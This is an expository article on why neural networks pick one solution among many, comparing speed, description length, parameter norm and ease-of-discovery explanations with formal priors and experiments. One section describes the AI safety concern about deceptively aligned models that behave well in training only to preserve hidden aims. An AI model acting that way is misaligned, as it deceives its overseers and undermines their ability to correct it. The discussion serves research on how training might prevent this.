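# Speed, simplicity, parameter norm and ease of discovery as explanations of what neural networks learn

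## Why training picks one solution among many

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives the right answers on a collection of examples. For most modern networks, a vast number of different weight settings would give the same right answers on those examples but different answers on other inputs. Inductive bias is the term for whatever leads training to one of these solutions rather than another.

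Trained networks often settle on solutions that look fast or shallow, meaning that they reach the answer with less computation, or in fewer steps, than the network allows. Training may favor speed itself, but a preference for solutions with short descriptions or small weights would often produce the same kind of solution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, could also simply reach some solutions sooner than others.

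### Networks, loss and gradient descent

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results go to the next layer. In an ordinary network, a forward pass (one complete run from input to answer) takes the same number of operations whatever values the weights have, so it isn't obvious what a "fast" solution would be.

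Training starts from random weights, usually small ones. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones across the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. In practice nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, which estimates each step from one example or a small batch.

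Even a network with only two weights can fit its training data in many ways. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). On the new input (1, 0), these three pairs give 5, 3 and 1. The training loss is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them.

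Gradient descent still ends at one of them. With squared error as the loss, the gradient here is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so training can only move the weights along that direction. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 2), and weights that start at (1, 0) end at (1.8, 1.6). Weights that start at (5, 0) don't move, because they already fit perfectly.

### How many solutions there are

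According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a network with D weights, trained on N examples with q output numbers each, must satisfy qN equations to fit the examples exactly. When D exceeds qN, the network is overparameterized, and the equations can have infinitely many solutions.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so it helps to count functions instead of weights. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. After training on 64 of these strings, a network could label the other 64 in 2⁶⁴ ways, about 2 × 10¹⁹, all consistent with the training data. A learner that picked among these labelings at random would do no better than chance on the unseen strings. The trained networks did much better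 than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

Neural networks can represent bad solutions as well as good ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image data set with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The same networks classify new images well when trained on the true labels, so training must be passing over an enormous number of poor solutions that the networks could have represented.

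Networks that fit their training data equally well can learn different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training strings. One accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but did not nest properly. Of the 270, 66 accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule would, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to the nesting rule. Another 18 went by the first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data and that these networks applied only to the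 unfamiliar strings. Many of the rest fell in between.

### Where the bias comes from

At least four parts of the procedure can affect which solution training picks: the architecture (how the layers are built and connected), the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into steps), and any explicit penalty the designer adds. Experiments have varied each of these while the networks still fit the training data nearly perfectly.

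Depth strongly affected which rule the networks learned for the brackets. Of the 66 networks that learned the counting rule exactly, 61 had one layer, none had two, and five had three. The number of attention heads per layer, the study's measure of width, had no significant effect. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, and every LSTM that fitted the data leaned toward the nesting rule.

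In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier with plain SGD at a low learning rate (the size of each step), changing only the scale of the initial random weights. Accuracy on the training images stayed above 99.5% at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap essentially unchanged.

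That gap depends on other training choices, though. Under Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread across starting scales shrank to 4.3 percentage points. Plain SGD with a tenfold larger learning rate still showed a spread of 23.8 points, but adding a penalty on large weights cut it to 0.3. Das and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the starting point is a property of the whole training recipe, and this seems right. A bias measured under one recipe may therefore not carry over to another.

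The choice of optimizer can affect what a network learns even when accuracy doesn't show the difference. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, where the signal is weak, different optimizers can select different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Starting from identical weights, the network formed more compact internal representations when trained with an optimizer called Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW, and it forgot less of the earlier versions.

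The most common explicit penalty is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. In the bracket study, every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned the counting rule, whereas 18 of the 30 trained without it relied on the first symbol. But weight decay favored counting only in networks with one or three layers. It favored nesting in networks with two, so which rule counts as "simple" seems to depend on the network.

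Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularization" to mean giving up some fit to the data in exchange for a simpler solution, and "inductive bias" to mean only breaking ties among perfect fits. Weight decay is regularization in this sense when it is strong enough to reduce accuracy on the training data. Weak weight decay mostly decides between solutions that fit about equally well, which makes it a source of inductive bias like the other three.

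Chance affects which rule a network learns. In the bracket study, changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the examples, could shift a network's score on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. The mix of examples also matters. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the share of networks that learned each rule on the same task by reweighting the training data, even though both rules fit that data perfectly.

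### Four explanations that are easy to confuse

According to the speed explanation, training favors solutions that take less computation to run. This preference is a speed prior only if it operates in addition to how well a solution fits the data. A quick solution might instead win because it leaves more of the network free to reduce the loss. Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in the report *Scheming AIs*, separating properties that help a model score well in training from properties that training favors in addition to the score.

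The description-length explanation holds that training favors functions or programs that take few bits to specify. The parameter-norm explanation holds that training favors solutions with small weights, as measured by a single number such as the sum of their squares. The ease-of-discovery explanation holds that training ends with whatever solution gradient descent reaches quickly and reliably from a usual starting point. This is a different sort of explanation because it concerns the path training takes, and the final solution need not be special in any other way.

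One example shows how hard these explanations are to separate. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a network that learns to sort pictures into two classes, one containing blue figures of one shape and the other containing red figures of another shape. Color and shape predict the class equally well. Hubinger reports that when the colors are then swapped, the network always classifies by color.

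A network can tell red from blue with one layer, by adding up the red in the picture, subtracting the blue and checking the sign. This solution has a short description, because the same couple of numbers repeat for every pixel, and its weights can stay small, because thousands of pixels all push the total the same way. Gradient descent is also likely to find it early, since each small change toward it lowers the loss from the first step. A shape detector would probably have to find edges, join them into corners and compare the arrangement, which takes more layers, more parts and more total weight. It would also take longer to find, because an edge detector does little to lower the loss until later layers use it. The color result therefore fits all four explanations, and by itself it doesn't show which is right.

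Parameter norm and ease of discovery are especially likely to favor the same solution. In the two-weight example, training from (0, 0) reached (1, 2), whose squares add up to 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that gradient descent started at zero, in the limit of tiny steps, always reaches the smallest-norm exact fit in linear problems of this type. For larger networks, Pascanu and colleagues give the intuition that more weights mean many more minima of the loss, so a method that moves in small local steps will probably find one near where it started. If it started near zero, that minimum will have small weights.

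The finished network can be misleading about why training picked it. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that learns a linear function with no penalty of any kind. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many arrangements of those units fit the function exactly. The paper proves that SGD from small enough starting weights still turns every unit to point almost exactly along or against the target direction. The exact fits with the smallest possible parameter norm are also aligned this way.

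In the proof, training reaches the lower-norm solution because the weights start out tiny. While they are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and the gradient pulls each unit toward one of the two directions, whatever angle it started from. The end result alone might suggest that training minimizes the norm, but if SGD starts at an exact fit with unaligned units, it stays there even though the norm is larger.

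Writers use the word "simple" for small weights, smooth functions and short descriptions alike, which adds to the confusion. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the shared name makes these look like one familiar principle. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the size of the weights depends on how one parameterizes the function, so a solution can be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

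### Why the question arose in AI safety

Researchers in AI safety became interested in inductive bias because they worried about models that secretly pursue their own aims. Such a model might behave well during training only because it has worked out that this will preserve its aims until it can act on them. It would look the same on the training data as a model with the intended aims, so Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that only inductive bias could determine which one training produces. The secretive model has to do extra reasoning, so a preference for speed would count against it. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning may also take up space in the weights, in which case a preference for simplicity could count against it too. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already contrasted penalties on computation time and description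 length, and said that penalizing computation time could both help and hurt. A later post, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, discussed a speed prior as something developers might deliberately build into training. One reader asked in reply about research suggesting that SGD on deep networks already has a bias toward minimal depth.

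## What speed can mean when every forward pass costs the same

The speed prior comes from the theory of prediction, where a learner treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data. Favoring fast programs has a clear meaning there because programs differ in how long they run. An ordinary neural network's forward pass takes the same amount of computation whatever its weights, so applying a speed prior to networks means choosing some other quantity that the weights can change. Which solution counts as the fast one can depend on that choice.

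### Levin complexity and the formal speed prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that ignores running time. It assigns each piece of data the probability that a universal computer would print it when running a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of |p| bits has probability 2^(−|p|), so shorter programs count more. But no algorithm can compute the probabilities the method assigns to data.

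Leonid Levin's complexity measure adds a charge for time. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it by scoring each program on its length plus the logarithm of the time it takes, and then picking the lowest score:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) among programs p that output x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. Doubling the running time adds as much to the score as lengthening the program by one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps (about a million) therefore scores 120, and so does a 110-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps.

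The logarithm comes from a search procedure, also due to Levin, that runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the total time. A program that needs t steps finishes after the search has run for about t × 2^|p| steps, the logarithm of which is |p| + log₂ t. So Levin complexity measures how long a brute-force search takes to find a program for x. Even this formal notion of speed is partly about ease of discovery, although gradient descent searches very differently.

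Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) turned this into a probability distribution. His earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives it from the postulate that the total probability of all data that take longer than t to compute is inversely proportional to t. A procedure called GUESS draws samples from the distribution. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, then sets a limit of 2ⁱ steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then runs a universal computer. Each time the computer needs another bit of its program, GUESS chooses the bit by a coin toss and halves the remaining time.

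Each program bit is therefore expensive twice over, because it has to come up right by chance and it also uses up half the time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, make this explicit by rewriting Schmidhuber's prior, up to a constant factor, as a sum over all programs that output x. They also introduce a variant that follows Levin's measure directly:

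Schmidhuber's prior: S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

In Schmidhuber's version, one extra bit counts against a program as much as a fourfold increase in running time. Both formulas depend on program length as well as speed, and the preference for speed is fairly mild. Under S_Kt, being 20 bits shorter makes up for running a million times slower.

Filan and colleagues also proved the first general bounds on how well these priors predict. Suppose a program generates a sequence in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Predictors based on either prior then make a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For sequences that involve chance, the paper proves a bound for S_Kt but not for S_Fast.

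No polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on all inputs. If one existed, we could use it to build, in polynomial time, a sequence whose next symbol is always the one with the lower probability under the approximation. A predictor using the approximation would then be wrong every time, contradicting the bound on its errors. The formal speed priors are therefore idealized standards for prediction, and nobody trains networks with them.

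### Steps, circuit size and depth

Hubinger's post *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats "the speed prior" as a family of priors that measure speed differently. One measure is the number of steps a program takes, either the maximum over all inputs or the average over the inputs that usually occur. Two other measures treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations (gates) connected by wires. Circuit size is the number of gates, and serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

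The parity of 64 bits shows how much these measures can differ. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR gives the parity of two bits, and XORing all 64 bits together gives the parity of the whole string.

One way to compute the parity of 64 bits is to store the answer for every possible input in a table with 2⁶⁴ rows, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and look up the right row. A chain instead XORs the first two bits, then XORs the result with each remaining bit in turn, for 63 XORs in total. A balanced tree also uses 63 XORs, but it combines the bits in 32 pairs, then the 32 results in 16 pairs, and reaches a single bit after six rounds.

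| | Full table | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting each lookup or XOR as one | 1 | 63 | 63 |
| Circuit size, in two-input gates | about 2⁶⁹ | 63 | 63 |
| Serial depth | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Length when written out | 2⁶⁴ bits | a few lines of code | a few lines of code |

The table is faster if a lookup counts as one step. But it is enormous as a circuit, because a straightforward version needs a separate detector for each of the 2⁶³ inputs with odd parity and must combine their outputs. Counting a lookup as one step also assumes that access time doesn't depend on the table's size. A reader of Hubinger's post points out that in three-dimensional space, the time to reach an entry would grow at least as fast as the cube root of the table's size. That cube root is about 2.6 million here.

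The chain and the tree each use 63 gates, the fewest that can combine 64 inputs into one output when each gate takes two inputs. They differ only in serial depth. Both have short descriptions, so a preference for short programs would give little reason to choose between them. They also give the same answer on every input, so testing a network's answers could not reveal which one it uses.

The maximum and average number of steps are equal here, because the chain takes 63 steps on every input. They differ if inputs vary in length. Suppose nine inputs in ten contain only 8 bits followed by padding, and the chain stops when it reaches the padding. It then takes 7 steps on the short inputs and 63 on the full ones, so the maximum is still 63 but the average falls to 12.6.

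Confusing the measures can lead to wrong predictions about networks. Hubinger argues that selecting for speed should hurt performance, citing experiments on "double descent". In these, error on new data peaks at about the size where a network can only just fit its training data, then falls as the network grows. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is at the peak. But a reader replied that the experiments vary the width of the layers, and networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger accepts that the argument fails for depth, since networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform equally well.

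### Serial depth in real networks

A network layer can contain several operations that must run in sequence, so counting layers gives only a rough idea of serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a sum of n numbers as a balanced tree of additions with depth log₂ n. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2 (a multiplication and a ReLU), the second contributes 4 because it also adds four numbers, and the output contributes 3. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives upper bounds on serial depth from 4,490 for the smallest model analyzed to 11,662 for the largest.

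Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens (short pieces of text):

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, whereas doubling the width adds only 4 per layer.

A single layer can do more than one XOR. A network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can compute 64-bit parity by adding up the bits and folding the total back and forth between 0 and 1. This computation has a depth of 16 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, which makes it deeper than the XOR tree even though the network has only one hidden layer.

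Both papers define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and stays within a size limit. Without this limit, an exponentially large lookup table could compute any function at a depth roughly equal to the number of inputs. Sheffield and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁶ gates.

This definition suits the purpose of both papers, which is to find out how much reasoning a language model could do without writing any of it down. It is less suited to detecting a speed prior. The shallowest circuit for parity has a depth of 6, so a network that computes parity through the 63-step chain still has a depth of 6 under this definition. To learn whether training picked the chain or the tree, researchers have to measure how the trained network reaches its answer.

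### Why speed alone is not a usable prior

The probabilities in a prior have to add up to 1. Hubinger notes that they can't if they depend only on the running time of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Adding instructions that never run changes a program without changing its running time, so infinitely many programs can take the same number of steps. These programs would all have equal weight, and the total would be infinite.

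The formal speed priors avoid this through the factor 2^(−|p|). They use a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another, and the Kraft inequality guarantees that the factors for any such set add up to at most 1. Dividing each factor by a running time of at least one step cannot raise the total. The length term, which is a simplicity term, therefore makes the sum finite.

Circuit size needs no separate length term. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, so a weight that shrinks fast enough with each added gate has a finite total. Hubinger's explanation is that the number of gates is already a kind of description length. But it differs from program length. Listing the type and two sources of every gate in the parity tree takes roughly 1,100 bits, and the list grows with the number of inputs, while a program that loops over the inputs hardly grows.

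A single network that stores its weights at fixed precision has only finitely many possible settings, so the problem of infinite totals does not arise. Memorization is a more serious problem. Hubinger argues that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table of the training data. A table of a million examples of 64-bit parity fits all of them perfectly, using one lookup each, but gives no output for any other input.

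A preference for low depth would also select the table, but only on tasks where the rule's shallowest circuit is deeper than the table's. A table of a million examples has a circuit depth of about 25, so the parity tree is much shallower. A reader raised essentially this objection, and Hubinger replied that for realistic tasks it is a mild assumption that the intended rule is deeper than a table.

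A preference for speed can also lead to a solution that fails on new inputs even though it isn't a lookup table. Hubinger imagines training a model to simulate spheres bouncing in a box, with data in which most spheres collide only with close neighbors. The fastest solution checks only for local collisions, so it fails once the spheres mix. Similarly, if the last 32 bits were zero in every training example for parity, a model could skip them. That would save 32 of the 63 XORs but give the wrong answer on half of all possible inputs.

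For these reasons, proposals for a speed prior usually combine speed with simplicity, which requires deciding how many extra bits of program length a given saving in time can offset. Levin's measure treats halving the running time as equivalent to shortening the program by one bit. That ratio makes sense for a search that runs all programs in parallel, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent should follow it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post that builds on conversations with Hubinger, leaves the ratio open and suggests estimating it by experiment.

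### The fixed-runtime objection

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks that none of this applies to neural networks. In an exchange with Hubinger, Belrose argued that deep learning searches over the weights of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than over Turing machines or circuits of varying size. Hubinger answered that it is easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose did not see how this could work and asked for an example.

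Belrose is right about literal running time. Suppose a network has 70 layers, each able to carry out one round of XORs. One setting of the weights runs the chain in 63 layers. Another runs the tree in six and passes the result unchanged through the other 64. On the same hardware, both take the same time. The loss contains no term for running time, and no change to the weights could shorten the run, so the gradient can't favor an algorithm for its speed.

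The fixed structure does limit depth. If the same kind of network had only ten layers, it could run the tree but not the chain. Training would then produce a fast solution because the slow one doesn't fit, which is different from a preference between two solutions that both fit.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts that networks run for a fixed number of layers and attributes the pressure for speed to developers. Developers with a limited budget who let a network run twice as long on each training example can train on only half as many examples, so they have a reason to choose networks that run briefly. This incentive can't explain why a particular network would learn a solution that uses fewer layers than it has.

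### What the weights can still change

Despite this objection, networks could still have a speed prior in a different sense, because the weights determine how much of the fixed circuit contributes to the answer. In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to a running total that continues to the next layer. A layer that adds nothing useful still takes the usual amount of computation, but it doesn't change the answer. Effective depth, which a later section covers, measures how many layers affect the answer.

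This reply shows that the chain and the tree can differ measurably inside one network, but it does not explain why training would favor the tree. Training might favor it only because it leaves 64 layers available to lower the loss further, whereas a speed prior would have to favor it even when those layers could not lower the loss.

Some looped networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, have a halting unit that can end the loop after any iteration. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the depth of a looped Transformer as the depth of one iteration times the number of iterations. With a halting unit, the weights determine that number, so Belrose's premise no longer holds. But if the designer adds a ponder cost, which is a penalty for each extra iteration, the network may stop early because of that penalty. Evidence for a speed prior would have to come from networks that stop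 early without a ponder cost.

Language models can also vary their running time by writing more or fewer tokens, since each token takes one forward pass. A model could give the parity of 64 bits immediately, or write out the running parity after every bit and take more than 60 passes. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have been adding serial computation mainly by having models write more tokens, while the depth of a single pass in openly available models has grown little.

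During the first stage of training, however, a language model predicts the next token of existing text. The text sets the number of forward passes, so Belrose's objection still applies. Training can change that number only once the model learns from text it writes itself, as in reinforcement learning, where rewards depend on its answers. Developers sometimes penalize length at that stage, and the penalty affects the evidence in the same way as a ponder cost.

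The appropriate measure of speed therefore depends on what the weights of a given network can change:

| Kind of network | What the weights can change | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | How many layers contribute to the answer | Serial depth of the computation it actually carries out, estimated by effective depth |
| Looped, with a fixed number of iterations | How many iterations contribute | The same, counted in iterations |
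| Looped, with a halting unit | How many iterations run | Average steps for typical cost, maximum steps for the worst case |
| Language model that writes out its reasoning | How many tokens it writes | Number of tokens, along with the serial depth used in each pass |

The table has no row for circuit size because the number of operations in one pass is the same for every setting of the weights. Circuit size becomes useful when researchers compare networks of different sizes, or remove connections from a trained network to see how few it needs.

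## Simplicity as description length

The description-length explanation has one advantage over the speed explanation, which is that researchers have found a way to weaken the supposed preference for simple functions in real networks and see how this affects learning. Their experiments depend on how they measure a function's complexity.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its substitutes

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

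The value of K(x) depends on the programming language. According to the invariance theorem, changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every string, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. The constant hardly matters for very long strings. But the main experiments below use 128-bit strings, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that, so a different language could in principle rank those strings differently.

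No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string, so experiments use computable substitutes, usually Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. It counts the distinct patterns that appear as one reads through a string. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 strings of seven bits can be written as a 128-bit string by listing its answers in order. In the version that Mingard and colleagues use, a string of 128 zeros scores 7 and the most irregular strings score about 179. Writing out such a string takes only 128 bits, so the scores are not literal program lengths.

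A compression measure can also miss a pattern completely. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) point out in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that a short program can generate the digits of π, but they look random to a compressor. Other substitutes include the number of operations in the shortest logical formula for the function, and entropy, which is low when nearly all the function's outputs are the same. These measures broadly agree, but the string 0101... has very low Lempel–Ziv complexity and the highest possible entropy.

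### What networks with random weights compute

P(f) is the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes the function f. It is the neural network version of Solomonoff's idea of running random programs.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated P(f) for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights and counted how often each function came up. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so if they were all equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice.

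Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of all draws. If this pattern continues down to functions too rare to sample, P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the data fit an upper bound that falls exponentially:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

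Here K̃(f) is the substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

Dingle and colleagues derive the bound from the fact that common outputs can be given short codes. Given a description of the network, a short program can run through all the weight settings (at some fixed precision), list the functions they compute, and assign shorter codes to functions that appear more often. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs a code of about 11 bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than 11 bits plus the length of the program and the description of the network. A function whose shortest description is long must therefore be rare.

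The argument requires the network, apart from its weights, to have a short description. Many systems other than networks meet this condition. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound fits the folding of RNA molecules and a model of financial trading. The bound failed for a map based on a large random matrix, which takes many bits to describe. That map produced some outputs much more often than others, but the frequent outputs were not simple.

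The bound implies that any function networks strongly favor must be simple, but it doesn't explain why they favor some functions over others. It also sets no lower limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can be very rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) partly addresses this second gap by showing that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't have much probability in total.

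### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results don't show whether the bias in P(f) is why trained networks do well on new data. One way to test this is to change the bias, but in ReLU networks, changing the distribution of the random weights hardly changes P(f).

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This is the published version of the 2023 paper on seven-bit strings described earlier. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, and their random weights came from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1 and 8.

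With large weights, each tanh layer magnifies small differences between inputs. After ten layers, two strings that differ in one bit can produce unrelated answers, so the network labels strings almost at random. The 2023 version includes an argument that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, the bias disappears and every function is equally likely. Changing the weight scale therefore changes the bias even if the architecture stays the same.

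Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at scale 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions are far more numerous. At scale 1, P(f) falls about as fast as the number of functions rises, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. At scale 8, P(f) falls too slowly to cancel the growth, and nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

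The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target function. On simple targets, the networks that started at scale 8 made many more errors on new strings than those that started at scale 1. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly.

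As expected, networks that started at scale 1 usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those that started at scale 8 usually settled on a more complex one. In one experiment with 100 training strings, every scale-1 network learned a function with a complexity of about 70 or less, and every scale-8 network learned one with a complexity of about 70 or more.

P(f) also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all strings has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples. If ε is 10% and m is 64, the chance is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues calculated this chance for the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the probability that a random network has that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities that training produced, although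 the calculation uses nothing about gradient descent. A later section compares gradient descent with random sampling directly.

Networks trained on images behaved similarly. On handwritten digits and small photographs, larger starting weights or more tanh layers raised the error on new images. Randomizing a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the difference in error between small and large starting weights.

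Mingard and colleagues changed the supposed cause, and the effect appeared on simple targets and faded on complex ones, as the explanation predicts. This is stronger evidence than most studies of inductive bias provide, because most of them only observe what trained networks have in common and then look for a preference that would explain it.

The experiment still doesn't isolate description length, because networks with larger starting weights also start with a larger parameter norm. Das and colleagues' image classifiers, described earlier, also did worse with larger starting weights under plain SGD, and a penalty on large weights nearly removed the difference. So the tanh networks might have done worse partly because their weights stayed large. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment only tests the effect of weakening it.

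### Simple functions and unbalanced functions

A function can be simple just because it gives nearly the same answer to every input. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that this accounts for part of the bias toward simple functions in the simplest kind of network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers 1 if the total is above zero. With n binary inputs and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of input strings that get the answer 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

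A perceptron with two inputs shows why. Suppose the sizes of its weights are 2 and 1, and only their signs are random. With weights (2, 1), the perceptron outputs 1 on three of the four input strings. It does so on two strings with (2, −1), one with (−2, 1), and none with (−2, −1). The four choices of signs are equally likely, so each count from 0 to 3 is equally likely. The proof shows that the same holds for any number of inputs and almost any sizes of weights, with counts running from 0 to one less than the number of input strings.

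With seven inputs, the perceptron therefore has a 1/128 chance of outputting 0 for every string. Only one function does this, so it has the whole 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for about half the strings, and for each exact count of 1s, the same 1/128 is divided among all the functions with that count. The paper also proves that in very wide networks, each added ReLU layer leaves the bias toward unbalanced outputs at least as strong as before.

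Any very unbalanced function has a fairly short description, because one can just list the exceptions. A preference for imbalance will therefore look like a preference for short descriptions, even though it is much cruder. This affects the weight-scale experiment, where larger weights weakened the preference for unbalanced functions along with the preference for low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The method for generating the target functions also tended to make the simple ones unbalanced, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge.

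Imbalance is only part of the explanation. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, simple ones such as 0101... were much more common than average. In the 2023 version of the weight-scale study, networks with small starting weights learned, from 16 examples, the five-bit function whose outputs are 0011 repeated eight times. Exactly half of those outputs are 1, so a preference for imbalance could not have helped.

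The same networks had much more trouble with 1001 repeated eight times than with 0011 repeated eight times, although the two are equally balanced and have equally short descriptions. The 1001 pattern never appeared in 100 million random draws. With the inputs in numerical order, the 0011 pattern copies the fourth bit of the input, while the 1001 pattern checks whether the last two bits are equal, which is parity on two bits with the answer reversed. On parity of all five bits, which also has a very short program, the trained networks did worse than random guessing. Given seven-bit strings and 100 training examples, they learned both of the harder functions.

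A function with a short program is not necessarily easy for a network. A network built from weighted sums can easily copy one bit, but comparing two bits takes more work. A description language suited to networks would give copying a shorter description than comparing, but in most programming languages the two programs would be almost the same length.

The activation function (the fixed function each unit applies to its sum) also affects what counts as simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular tasks. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on data the network had not been trained on.

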